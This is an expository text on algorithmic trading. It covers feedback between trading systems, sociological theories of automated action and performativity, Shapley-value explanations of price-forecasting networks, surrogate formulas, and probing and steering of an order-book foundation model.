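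The order book from earlier shows why interaction between trading systems is a separate problem. A pension fund sells 500 shares, which uses up the bids at $20.00. One firm's network forecasts a further fall, and its system cancels 700 of the 900 shares bid for at $19.99. A second firm's network also forecasts a fall, so its system sells 300 shares, which uses up the remaining bids at that price. The price drops again, and both systems respond to the new drop. Each firm could accurately explain its own orders by saying that the price was falling, but that explanation would leave out the fact that the two systems were now causing much of the fall.

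Borch has also described such events in terms of crowds. The Conversation's *Financial trading bots have fascinating similarities to people* reports that programmers told him and his colleagues that their algorithms get carried away once they interact, and compares this with how people in a mob lose some of their independence. This is another anthropomorphic explanation, and it rightly directs attention to the group. But in the order book example, both networks computed their forecasts as usual, and each one's inputs changed because the other system had traded.

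In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US markets lost $1 trillion in less than half an hour, and many participants withdrew, which made it still harder to sell. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, relate such events to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. Perrow thought disasters were bound to happen in systems that combine complex interactions, which people cannot readily foresee or follow, with tight coupling, which leaves little time to intervene. The crash came several years before firms began adopting second-generation systems in growing numbers, so programs with readable rules can evidently produce such a crash.

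Min and Borch add that a safety practice that protects one firm can make the market less stable. For example, twenty firms might each have a rule to stop trading when the price falls 3% in a minute. The rule is a sensible precaution against a faulty network for each firm, but if all twenty stop together, the remaining sellers find few buyers. To anticipate this, a risk manager would need to know how many competitors have a similar rule, which no study of the firm's own network could reveal.

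### Whose action is an automated trade?

The sociologist Max Weber defined action as behaviour to which a person attaches a meaning, and social action as action that takes account of other people's behaviour. An accidental collision between two cyclists is not social action, but their attempts to avoid each other are. Weber also counted accepting money as social action, because people accept it in the expectation that others, mostly strangers, will accept it from them later.

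A first-generation trading system fits this definition fairly well. ATD's staff wrote a rule to sell when Goldman Sachs lowered its bid because they expected other dealers to follow. The program carried out the sale, but people at the firm had a reason for it, based on what others would do. Borch and Min argue in their paper on social action that Weber's notion is incompatible with second-generation systems, which develop their own rules. When a network's forecast leads to a purchase of 200 shares, perhaps nobody had a reason to buy at that moment.

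Borch himself, in ScienceNordic, describes these systems as having "semi-autonomy". People still choose the model, its data, what it is trained to predict and how much it can trade, as with the risk limit in the earlier example. Running a network is itself social action in Weber's sense, because its owners expect to profit from what other traders will do.

A comparison with index funds strengthens this reply. A saver's monthly payment into such a fund causes it to buy shares in hundreds of companies, many of which the saver has never heard of. Sociologists can understand these purchases as the saver's action without finding a motive for each one.

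The index fund, however, follows a rule that people wrote, and anyone can use that rule to explain why it bought a particular share. The wish to make money explains why a firm runs a network, but not why the network sold at 10:31 instead of buying. Weber wanted to explain the course of an action by its meaning, and the network's individual orders have no meaning that could explain them in this way. Borch and Min's claim is convincing for those orders. It is too strong if it means that Weber's concept no longer applies to markets where such systems trade, since people still set them up, limit them and switch them off.

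Weber's definition was also an idealisation, and he acknowledged that people mostly act while only half aware of what their actions mean to them. A floor trader who sold out of habit and found a reason afterwards would have fitted it poorly too. The contrast with machines looks strongest when the human trader is unusually reflective.

Other sociologists would drop the requirement of meaning. Airoldi (2023), in *Computational authority in platform society*, describes a growing consensus that theories of power can no longer ignore "nonhuman actants", citing Borch, and names Bruno Latour as an early advocate of a similar view. An actant is anything that makes a difference to what happens, with or without intentions. A neural network qualifies, but so do ATD's pricing equation and the cable that carries the firm's orders. The term gives sociologists a reason to study the network, but it doesn't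 identify what is new about it.

Lawyers and compliance staff have a practical interest in the question. Borch warns that a second-generation system could, in principle, teach itself a profitable but unethical or illegal strategy. US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order is executed. A network that only forecasts prices cannot learn to spoof, but one that chooses its own orders might learn to post large bids and then cancel them because this helps it sell at a better price. The network has no intentions, and its builders may never have thought of the tactic. The firm can look for it by counting how often the network cancels large bids just after a sale. If managers are shown this pattern and leave the system running, they will find it much harder to say that nobody intended it.

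### Models that change the market they predict

Sociologists of finance have long argued that financial models shape markets as well as describe them, an idea they call performativity. The main example given by MacKenzie, its best-known proponent, is the Black–Scholes formula for option prices. Traders used the formula to find options that looked underpriced or overpriced, and their trades moved prices closer to the formula's values.

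Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, worries that it may be too easy to call a model performative. Markets are social practices, so people's ideas about them will always affect them somehow. On a loose standard, any model that people trade on is performative, and the term explains little. A stricter standard requires that using the model makes the market more like the model.

Using a model can also make its assumptions less accurate. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes how traders who hedge with a model such as Black–Scholes can undermine the price behaviour it assumes. Its main example is the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. Portfolio insurance, a popular strategy at the time, aimed to limit a fund's losses by selling shares or futures as prices fell. Suppose a fund wants three months' protection against any fall below today's price, and volatility is 20% a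 year. Ignoring interest, the Black–Scholes formula gives these holdings for every 100 shares the fund would own without protection.

| Immediate fall in the share price | Shares to hold |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| 5% | 32 |
| 10% | 16 |

The formula assumes that prices move smoothly and that the fund's own sales do not affect them. One small fund could come close to meeting those conditions, but if many large funds follow the same table, they all sell after the first fall and help cause the next one.

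People could read the assumptions behind Black–Scholes and ask what would happen if everyone relied on them. Svetlova and Arnoldi note that even unrealistic models of this kind gave people a causal mechanism to reason with, such as diversification reducing risk. A neural network comes with no stated assumptions. The nearest equivalent is the market in its training data, which at first did not include the network's own trades.

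A network's trades may still make its forecasts come true. Suppose a pattern in the order book normally comes before a rise of one cent. A network learns this, and its firm buys in proportion to the forecast whenever the pattern appears. For each cent of forecast rise, those purchases push the price up by half a cent within the forecast period, so the total rise is now 1.5 cents. After the firm retrains the network on the new data, the network forecasts 1.5 cents, the firm buys more, and the price rises 1.75 cents. With further retraining, the forecast approaches two cents, of which only one would have occurred without the firm's purchases.

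This meets the stricter standard, although the network contains no theory of the market. Unlike with Black–Scholes, outsiders do not know the forecast, so they cannot see the market moving towards it. The firm might be pleased that its forecasts are so accurate, but it would struggle to profit from the additional cent, because its buying raises the price it pays and its selling pushes the price back down.

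The firm could find out by not trading on a random tenth of the occasions when the pattern appears. If the price then rises by one cent instead of two, the quants know that their own orders account for the other cent. The firm would give up some profit, but the quants would not have to explain any of the network's weights.

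## Shapley values applied to a network that predicts prices and order flow

When the quant in the earlier example tested whether the network had "panicked", returning cancellations to their usual level raised the forecast by 0.1 cents, but the same change raised it by 0.2 cents once the fall in futures had been removed. The effect of an input can therefore depend on which other inputs the quant has already changed. The Shapley value, the game theory rule behind many attributions, averages an input's effect over every possible order of changing the inputs.

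### Dividing a forecast by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, order imbalance (how far bids outnumber offers) and the last return (the latest price change). Its forecasts, in tenths of a cent, are as follows.

| Inputs available | Forecast rise |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Order imbalance | 2 |
| Last return | 1 |
| Both | 5 |

If the imbalance comes first, it adds 2 and the return then adds 3. If the return comes first, it adds 1 and the imbalance then adds 4. The imbalance therefore gets the average of 2 and 4, which is 3, and the return gets the average of 3 and 1, which is 2. The two shares add up to the forecast of 5.

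With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the forecast when only those inputs are available. The fraction with the factorials is the chance that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j* when all the inputs are put in random order. If the model has only two inputs, this chance is always one half.

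The shares do not show how much of the forecast comes from the inputs interacting. The imbalance alone adds 2 and the return alone adds 1, but together they add 5. The extra 2 comes from the combination, and the rule splits it equally, giving shares of 3 and 2. A different network might forecast 3 from the imbalance alone, 2 from the return alone and 5 from both. Its shares would also be 3 and 2, although its inputs do not interact. If the return then went back to normal, the first network's forecast would drop to 2 and the other's to 3. A trader who saw only the shares could not have predicted either figure with confidence.

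A network needs a number for every input, so a quant cannot leave one out. Instead, quants usually replace the missing input with values from a background sample of past moments and average the resulting forecasts. When every input is replaced this way, the result is the network's average forecast over the sample, called the baseline. Each input's Shapley value is its share of the difference between a particular forecast and that baseline.

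### Ten Nasdaq shares in June 2024

*Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics* (Naviglio and Lillo, 2026) used Shapley values to find out what a network had learned from real trades. The data cover ten Nasdaq shares in June 2024. Five are large-tick shares, such as Intel and Pfizer, whose spread is nearly always the one-cent minimum. The other five, including Apple, Tesla and Nvidia, had average spreads of 1.7 to 6.3 cents.

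For every trade against a visible order, they recorded the signed volume, which is the number of shares traded, positive if the buyer started the trade and negative if the seller did. They also recorded the return from the midpoint just before the trade to the midpoint just before the next one. They dropped the first and last half hour of each day and the most extreme observations. They used the first half of the data for training and the second half for testing.

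The network takes the last 20 returns and the last 20 signed volumes, passes them through layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and forecasts the next return and signed volume. It has 8,930 trainable parameters. The benchmark is a vector autoregression, a linear model that forecasts each quantity as a weighted sum of the same 40 inputs.

On the test data, the network forecast returns better than the linear model for nine of the ten shares. *R*² rose from 4.3% to 9.1% for Tesla, but only from 3.6% to 3.7% for Pfizer. Gilead was the exception, with an *R*² of 5.0% for the linear model and 4.3% for the network. The network forecast signed volume better than the linear model for seven shares, but worse for Bank of America, Cisco and Pfizer.

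These scores are good for financial data, but they don't show that trading on the forecasts would be profitable. An *R*² of 9% means that the forecasts typically vary about 0.3 times as much as the returns. If the midpoint usually moves by half a cent between trades, a typical forecast is a move of 0.15 cents, well below the half-cent it costs to buy at the best offer instead of the midpoint.

### What the network had learned

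With 40 inputs there are about 1.1 trillion sets to average over, so Naviglio and Lillo used DeepExplainer, a program that approximates Shapley values for neural networks. It is part of the widely used SHAP software library.

Most of the credit went to the latest trade. A recent purchase raised the forecasts of both the price and further buying, and a recent sale lowered both. The effect levelled off for large trades, so a purchase ten times as big raised the forecast by far less than ten times as much.

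The last return worked differently, mainly as a state variable that changed how the network responded to the last trade. When a purchase had left the price unchanged, the return input pushed the forecasts further up, but it pushed them back down when the purchase had come with a price change. Naviglio and Lillo suggest that the price may not yet reflect the buying pressure in the first case and may already do so in the second. In a linear model, a return of zero would get almost no credit, because each input's share is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its average.

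They found this by plotting the credit given to the last return against the signed volume of the last trade. For a linear model the plot would be flat, so any slope or jump indicates an interaction. Plotting the shares across thousands of forecasts shows some of what a list of shares for a single forecast hides.

They also checked the patterns against the market by grouping actual outcomes in the same way as the network's forecasts. The shapes broadly matched, but for large-tick shares the forecasts responded more unequally to earlier price rises and falls than actual outcomes did. A trader who relied only on the attributions could have mistaken this extra asymmetry for a feature of the market.

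### Replacing the network with a formula

Naviglio and Lillo then wrote a formula with the same features. In simplified notation, it is

next return = *a* + *A* tanh(*bv*) + sign(*v*) × [*C* − *B* tanh(*k*|*r*|)],

where *v* is the last signed volume and *r* the last return. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, and sign(*v*) is 1 after a purchase and −1 after a sale. A second equation of the same form forecasts signed volume. Each has six constants, which they fitted to the training data.

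The next table uses invented constants: *a* = 0, *A* = *C* = 0.10 cents, *B* = 0.25 cents, *b* = 1/200 per share and *k* = 2 for each cent of price movement.

| Last trade | Price change | Volume term | Return term | Forecast, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of 100 shares | None | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Purchase of 1,000 shares | None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Purchase of 1,000 shares | One cent | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

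A trader could object to the last row, for instance, because a one-cent rise after news should not reverse.

The formula uses only the latest trade, yet it forecast well. The table shows the average *R*² on the test data across the five shares in each group.

| Forecast | Linear model | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, large-tick shares | 6.1% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Return, small-tick shares | 4.0% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
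| Signed volume, large-tick shares | 2.7% | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Signed volume, small-tick shares | 9.7% | 11.6% | 11.8% |

The formula predicted returns better than the network for seven of the ten shares, while the network did better for Intel, Apple and Tesla. A longer version of the formula, which applies the same shapes to the last 20 trades with fading weights, hardly improved the return forecasts, but it predicted signed volume better than the network for all ten shares.

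The formula's success may partly reflect a weak network. The network had all the information in the formula plus 38 more inputs, and it was flexible enough to imitate the formula closely. Yet it often did worse, which suggests that it had fitted noise or had not trained well. A trading firm with years of data might have a much stronger network that a formula with a dozen constants could not match. Researchers also already knew that order flow persists and that the effect of a trade on the price levels off with size, so they could have reached the formula without the attributions. Naviglio and Lillo want tests on longer periods, more assets and different market conditions.

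### A trading agent copied by a linear rule

Naviglio and Lillo fitted their formula to market data rather than to the network's output, so it is an alternative to the network, not a surrogate for it. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, built a surrogate for a program that chooses its own trades. The program's policy is the rule that links each market situation to an action, and training a simpler policy to copy it is called policy distillation.

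Their trading agent used order book data to decide whether to hold one unit of an asset, hold nothing or sell one unit short. It estimated the profit from each action with boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, rather than with a neural network. The distillation method works with either kind of model because it needs only the agent's decisions and its estimates of each action's value. In other experiments, Dispoto and his co-authors applied the method to neural networks that had learned to balance a pole and to drive a car out of a valley.

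Ordinary copying treats every decision as equally important. Suppose choosing correctly between buying and selling is worth 0.01 cents at 99 moments out of 100 and 5 cents at the other. A copy that matches the agent on the 99 small decisions but gets the big one wrong loses 5 cents, whereas a copy that gets only the big one right loses 0.99 cents. The method of Dispoto and colleagues therefore gives extra weight to the agent's advantage, which is how much better an action is expected to do than the agent's average choice, while still penalising differences from the agent's other decisions.

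The resulting linear policy relied mainly on two inputs, the sizes of the best bid and the best offer. It bought when the bid size was larger and sold when the offer size was larger. In the opening example, with 500 shares at the best bid and 200 at the best offer, it would have bought. A standard importance chart for the boosted trees gave noticeable weight to most of the inputs and did not reveal this rule.

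The copy earned roughly what the agent earned in the simulation, but it may have dropped patterns that a linear rule cannot express. The copy's rule made money only because the simulation had no trading costs, such as the spread, so a manager has good reason to ask whether the agent follows the same rule. If it does, the firm should not run the agent.

### An execution network and 77 straight lines

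A surrogate is more useful when its builders measure where it stops working. Leal, Lauriere and Lehalle (2020) did this in *Learning a Functional Control for High-Frequency Finance* for a network that decides how fast to buy or sell a large block of shares. Trading quickly moves the price against the firm, and trading slowly leaves the firm exposed to price changes. The researchers wanted to answer financial regulators' requests for explanations of such networks. Lehalle worked at Capital Fund Management, a Paris investment firm.

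The network sets a trading speed every five minutes, 77 times a day, based on the time and the number of shares left to trade. One version also takes the trader's risk aversion as an input. The network was trained first on simulated prices and then on two years of data for 19 Toronto stocks. It is tiny, with three layers of five units, but it still outputs a speed without the reasons for it.

Banks already had a textbook solution to a simplified version of the problem. In that solution, the trading speed at each time of day is a straight-line function of the shares left. Leal and her co-authors therefore fitted a straight line to the network's decisions at each of the 77 times. If the line for 11:00 were 50 shares plus 2% of the shares left, the network would trade about 250 shares in the next five minutes when it had 10,000 left. Each line's *R*² measures how much of the variation in the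 network's speed the line captures.

When the penalty for holding shares grew with the square of the holding, as in the textbook, the lines explained almost all of the variation. Leal and her co-authors also tried a penalty that grew with the holding to the power 3/2, which they consider more realistic. With one setting for risk aversion, the lines again fitted well. With another, *R*² began the day at 40%, fell to 0% and rose to 80% by the end.

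According to the paper's abstract, the average distance between the network and its readable version stays small in the more realistic case, which is hard to reconcile with an *R*² of zero. Both could be true if the speed barely depended on the shares left at those times, because a line would then have little variation to explain. A reviewer would need the error in shares as well as the *R*². In a direct comparison, the largest relative error was 4% with the squared penalty and 35% with the other penalty.

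Leal and colleagues report a score for each time of day, so a risk manager could let the network set the pace when its line fits well and use the textbook schedule for the rest of the day.

### Two data feeds, one of them unused

Attributions become ambiguous when inputs move together. Suppose a firm receives a futures price through two data feeds, A and B, which always match. The network uses only feed A, and its forecast equals the latest price change on that feed. The average change is 0, and today both feeds show a change of 2.

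To calculate what the network would forecast from feed B alone, the quant has to fill in a value for feed A. The interventional, or marginal, version of the Shapley value draws A from the background sample without regard to B, which gives an average of 0. The conditional version uses the likely value of A given B, which is 2.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from neither feed | 0 | 0 |
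| Forecast from feed A | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast from feed B | 0 | 2 |
| Forecast from both feeds | 2 | 2 |
| Credit to feed A | 2 | 1 |
| Credit to feed B | 0 | 1 |

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) contains a similar example and treats the credit for the unused input as misleading. Chen, Janizek and colleagues are more flexible in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argue that the interventional version is true to the model, the conditional version is true to the data, and the choice between them should depend on the purpose.

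Trading desks often use Shapley values to find out what would happen if something broke. If feed B fails, the forecast does not change, so an engineer who trusted the conditional version would guard the wrong feed half the time. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise recommends the interventional version for finding faults in a model. The conditional version is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which data carry information about prices, since a model built on feed B would forecast just as well.

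But it requires the quant to score feed B by running the network on cases that never happen, where B shows 2 and A shows −1. A network that used both feeds could give unreliable forecasts for these cases, as with the altered inputs in the "panicked" example. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows the same problem in a plot where many of the points used for the calculation lie far from any training data. The conditional version avoids impossible cases but needs a second model of how the inputs relate to one another, which may itself be wrong. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious drawbacks.

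Order book inputs are strongly correlated. For example, the size of the best bid is part of the total size of all bids, and prices tend to rise around purchases. DeepExplainer replaces missing inputs with values from a background sample, so Naviglio and Lillo's attributions are closer to the interventional kind, which can rely on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Their comparison with actual outcomes partly compensates for this, because it used only situations that had occurred.

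### Compared with what?

The choice of background sample can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a linear model's forecast rises by 0.5 cents for each increase of 1 in the ratio of shares bid for to shares offered, and the ratio is now 3. If the background sample is the past month, when the ratio averaged 1, the ratio's attribution is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 cent. If the sample is the past hour, when the ratio averaged 4, the attribution is 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5 cents.

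Both answers are correct, because the order book is stronger than it was for most of the month and weaker than it was an hour ago. But a compliance officer who asks why the system bought could hear that the order book was a reason to buy or a reason not to, depending on which background sample the software uses. The firm should choose one background sample before anyone asks about a particular trade, and state it with every attribution.

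### When explanation methods disagree

A common alternative to Shapley values is LIME, which creates slightly altered copies of one case, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the results. In a test on credit data in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME had eight of their ten most important inputs in common but ranked them differently. The input that LIME ranked first, whether the applicant owned a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

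LIME has particular trouble with time series. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review, warns that LIME's explanations can change drastically from one moment to the next even when the model is stable. LIME's altered copies of the data can also break the links between successive values, for example by including interest rates that could not have followed from earlier ones.

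Methods sometimes disagree only because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods in which typical rank correlations were below 0.5, but argues that such comparisons reveal little unless the methods share a baseline and fill in missing inputs in the same way. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same inputs. A disagreement that remains after these checks is more worrying.

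Approximation adds another source of error. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) points out that DeepLIFT, the older technique DeepExplainer builds on, can give different attributions to two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. A quant can check DeepExplainer's attributions on a few hundred forecasts by adding the inputs in many random orders and averaging each input's effect. This is slower but follows the definition of Shapley values directly.

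If one explanation method attributes a losing trade to a data fault and another attributes it to the network's design, the people who built the network have a reason to prefer the first. A firm reduces the risk that they will pick the explanation that suits them if it chooses its method in advance.

### Equally accurate networks, different explanations

Even a perfect attribution describes only one network, and another might forecast equally well for different reasons. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility of S&P 500 shares from the previous 100 days. They combined four network designs with three optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights during training, and repeated each combination 13 times.

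Most of the combinations were about equally accurate when tested on 564,795 observations, with no statistically significant difference in error in 59 of 66 pairwise comparisons. A simple linear formula based on average volatility over longer periods had a lower error than any of the networks.

The Shapley values differed much more. For example, LSTM networks, which process their inputs as a sequence, gave most weight to recent days when trained with the optimiser Adam. When trained with another optimiser, Muon, they also relied strongly on a band of days further back. A risk manager who asked how much history mattered for volatility would have received a different answer depending on the optimiser, even though that choice hardly affected accuracy.

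The choice affected trading too. Cortesi and colleagues ranked shares by forecast volatility and used the rankings to build portfolios. Two networks of the same basic design produced Sharpe ratios of 0.42 and 0.41 before costs, but one replaced 16.3% of its portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. If each trade cost the same, the network with the higher turnover would be much more expensive to run. The firm could learn this from its trading records, without any attribution.

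Attributions can also vary with the cases being explained. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) drew 30 samples of 200 transactions and ranked the inputs by importance in each. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 for boosted trees and 0.50 for an LSTM. The LSTM's values came from DeepExplainer and the trees' from a different program, so the test does not show whether the network or the explanation method caused the LSTM's lower agreement. Either way, a desk that uses DeepExplainer on its own network would do well to repeat this check before putting a ranking in its records.

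### Whether a pattern will last

The ranking of inputs can also change over time. In *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025), the inputs that mattered most to neural networks for S&P 500 options differed between periods and depended on whether the networks received the Black–Scholes price as an input. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) describes research on property investment trusts that found similar shifts between the global financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the pandemic. It also notes that other work on stock returns had mostly calculated attributions for a single date or for the whole period, which would hide such changes.

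*Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) reports the opposite result for a model that estimates whether the market has reached a low point. The model's 20 most important inputs ranked in much the same order in the year to June 2024 and the year to June 2025, which the paper takes as evidence that the relationships the model had learned were stable. The model was a support vector machine, an older machine learning method, not a neural network.

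That conclusion goes too far, because Shapley values of this kind depend on the model and its inputs but not on what the market did next. In the earlier example, the network forecast 5, with 3 credited to the order imbalance and 2 to the last return. If competitors discover the pattern and trade on it until the average rise that follows is zero, the same inputs will still produce the same forecast and the same shares unless the firm retrains the network. The attributions would stay stable while the strategy lost money on average after costs.

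A quant can take outcomes into account by dividing the network's error, instead of its forecast, among the inputs. *Reasoning Externalization* mentions a method that does this and tracks the results over time to find out why a model has got worse. If knowing the order imbalance reduced the average squared error by 4 units in January but increased it by 1 in June, the quant knows to investigate that input. The calculation needs outcomes, so it can only detect the change after the forecasts have begun to fail.

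## What an order-book model represents inside

Shapley values divide a forecast among a network's inputs but leave out the numbers the network computes along the way. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those internal numbers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) applied it to a foundation model trained on order-book messages, to their knowledge the first such study of a model of this kind. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that users can adapt to many tasks.

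Mohl and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only on market messages would encode the state of the market. The question came from earlier work on the board game Othello, in which other researchers trained networks only on lists of moves and found that the networks' internal numbers encoded where the pieces stood.

### A model that receives only messages

The model has 8.2 million parameters, about 900 times as many as Naviglio and Lillo's network. It was trained on four years of messages, from 2022 to 2025, for eight large US shares: Alphabet, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and AMD. Each message records a new order, a cancellation or a trade. The software splits each message into 26 units called tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token. It can generate artificial order flow by repeating these predictions, so it is closer to a market simulator than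 to a program that picks trades.

The researchers never gave the model the order book itself. Anything it uses from earlier messages has to pass through its recurrent state, a block of 65,536 numbers in each of 13 layers. With each new token, the model scales down the old numbers and adds a contribution from that token.

### Order-flow imbalance

The researchers looked mainly for order-flow imbalance, which measures net buying pressure at the best prices over a run of messages. It differs from the order imbalance in the Shapley example, which compares the bids and offers in the book at one moment. For the bid side, message *n* contributes

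*b*(*n*) = 1{*P*(*n*) ≥ *P*(*n*−1)} × *q*(*n*) − 1{*P*(*n*) ≤ *P*(*n*−1)} × *q*(*n*−1),

where *P* is the best bid price, *q* is the number of shares bid for at that price, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not. The offer side's contribution, *a*(*n*), uses the best offer and swaps the two inequality signs. Order-flow imbalance is the sum of *b*(*n*) − *a*(*n*) over all the messages in the window.

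Here are two messages arriving at the order book from the opening example.

| Message | Best bid | Best offer | *b* | *a* | *b* − *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 500 at $20.00 | 200 at $20.01 | | | |
| New bid for 300 shares at $20.00 | 800 at $20.00 | 200 at $20.01 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Purchase of 200 shares at $20.01 | 800 at $20.00 | 400 at $20.02 | 0 | −200 | 200 |

The first message adds 300 shares to the best bid. The second removes all 200 shares at the best offer, which raises the offer price. The formula counts the removed shares as buying pressure, so the total is 500. It would also be 500 if the seller had cancelled those 200 shares instead.

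### Reading the imbalance from the state

A probe is a simple formula that predicts a known quantity from a network's internal numbers. Mohl and colleagues ran the model on 2,014 windows of 500 messages each, all for Alphabet shares in January 2026, a month outside the training data. They recorded the model's internal state near the end of each window and calculated the imbalance from the real order book. Their probe was a weighted sum of the state's numbers, which they fitted to the imbalance on some days and tested on others.

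An unrestricted probe using 65,536 numbers could fit 2,014 windows perfectly, as the model with 12,000 coefficients fit its data. The researchers therefore used a shrinkage penalty. They found that 64 combinations of the numbers predicted the imbalance as well as the full set. When they tested only on days later than those used for fitting, *R*² fell from 0.59 to 0.53.

| Quantity | Trained model | Untrained copy | Book snapshots |
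|---|---|---|---|
| Order-flow imbalance, last 500 messages | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Order-flow imbalance, last 10 messages | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Traded volume | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Volatility | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Shares waiting at the ten best prices on each side | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The untrained copy has the same design but random weights. Even a random network can retain some information about its latest inputs, which a flexible enough probe may extract. A probe for half the current spread scored 0.43 on the untrained copy and 0.83 on the trained model, so some of that result does not come from training. For the imbalance over 500 messages, the untrained copy scored 0.01, so information retained without training cannot explain the trained model's result.

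A snapshot of the order book at the end of the window scored just 0.12 when used to estimate earlier buying. This suggests that the probe was not simply guessing past buying from a representation of the current book in the model's state. For the number of shares waiting in the book, a snapshot from about 500 messages earlier did better than the model, which has no information about orders that its messages never mentioned.

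Neither control shows whether simple totals calculated from the messages would have done as well. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, by Acero of J.P. Morgan (2026), makes that comparison for models trained on simulated markets, where the true settings were known. A probe of a trained model recovered the share of momentum traders with an *R*² of 0.92, against 0.52 from 22 summary statistics and 0.42 from an untrained network. For the rate at which orders arrived, however, the corresponding scores were 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93, so a high score can be almost no evidence of what a network has learned.

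Mohl and colleagues also traced the imbalance signal back to individual messages. The newest message supplied 7% of the signal, and the latest 56 messages supplied half. In the untrained copy, a single message supplied 51%. Training evidently gave the part of the network that holds the signal a longer memory.

### New stocks and rare bursts

The researchers repeated the tests on the other seven training stocks and on two that the model had not been trained on, JPMorgan and Oracle. The imbalance was readable for both new stocks, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than patterns specific to the eight training stocks. But *R*² was close to zero for Meta and Microsoft, which were both in the training data.

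The reason seems to be rare bursts of one-sided trading. Suppose the imbalance is 1,000 shares, toward buying or selling, in 99 windows and 100,000 shares in the remaining one. That one window accounts for about 99% of the variance, so a probe that is perfect on the other 99 but misses the burst has an *R*² of only about 0.01. When Mohl and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of values at each end, or replaced the values with their ranks, *R*² was at least 0.4 for every stock.

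Those adjustments are reasonable for finding out what the model usually represents. They are less reassuring to a risk manager, because a desk can lose the most during a burst of one-sided orders. The probe's failure also doesn't show whether the model does not encode the bursts or encodes them in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

### Information in the state may go unused

A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. If a later layer multiplied the numbers encoding order-book imbalance by zero, the probe would be just as accurate, but the imbalance would not affect the forecasts.

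In *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, Huang and Wang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated returns with a hidden volatility that only the researchers knew. The network had to forecast the next squared returns from 21 past returns for each of six assets. A probe of the network's internal activations recovered the hidden volatility with an *R*² of 0.88, but the network's own output layer tracked it with an *R*² of only 0.75. With a training objective better suited to volatility, the probe reached 0.91 and the output layer 0.90.

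They also replaced the first network's output layer with their probe, which reduced the network's average absolute error by between 0.7% and 5%, depending on how quickly volatility cycled in the simulation. Part of the error therefore came from the output layer, but a quant who saw only the poor forecasts might have redesigned the whole network.

### Changing the state and watching the forecast

To test whether their model uses the imbalance, Mohl and colleagues changed its internal numbers, a technique called steering. They averaged the state over the third of windows with the most buying pressure and subtracted the average over the third with the most selling pressure. They added this difference, which points from selling towards buying, to the state at the last message in all 13 layers, in amounts that kept the state within the range of real windows along that direction. They then compared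 the model's forecasts of the next message for the same window with and without the change.

The probability that the next message would be a buy rose from 0.42 under the strongest push towards selling to 0.61 under the strongest push towards buying. A similar push for traded volume raised the probability of a trade from 0.002 to 0.090. Pushing towards high volatility made the price forecast nine times as wide.

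Any large push might move a forecast, so the researchers also tested directions that carried no meaning. They shuffled the labels that marked windows as high or low, calculated a direction from the shuffled groups in the same way, and scaled it to the size of the real one. They made 30 of these null directions for each quantity and added a purely random one. At every push size, the real direction's effect fell outside the range of the 30 shuffled ones. For buying pressure and volume, the shuffled directions had no effect on average. For volatility, large pushes along them also widened the price forecast, though far less than the real direction did, so part of the ninefold increase probably came from the size of the push alone.

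In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) made a blunter change to two general forecasting models, Toto and Chronos. They ran a model on Nasdaq-100 prices from a crash and recorded the mean and standard deviation of its internal numbers in one layer. When they imposed these values on the model as it processed a calm period, the forecast turned sharply down. They suggest using the method for stress tests. However, they compared crashes only with calm periods, and testing null directions (meaningless changes of equal size) would have strengthened the result. Numbers recorded while prices are falling may also carry only the downward trend, so this is weak evidence for their claim that the models have learned a concept of a crash.

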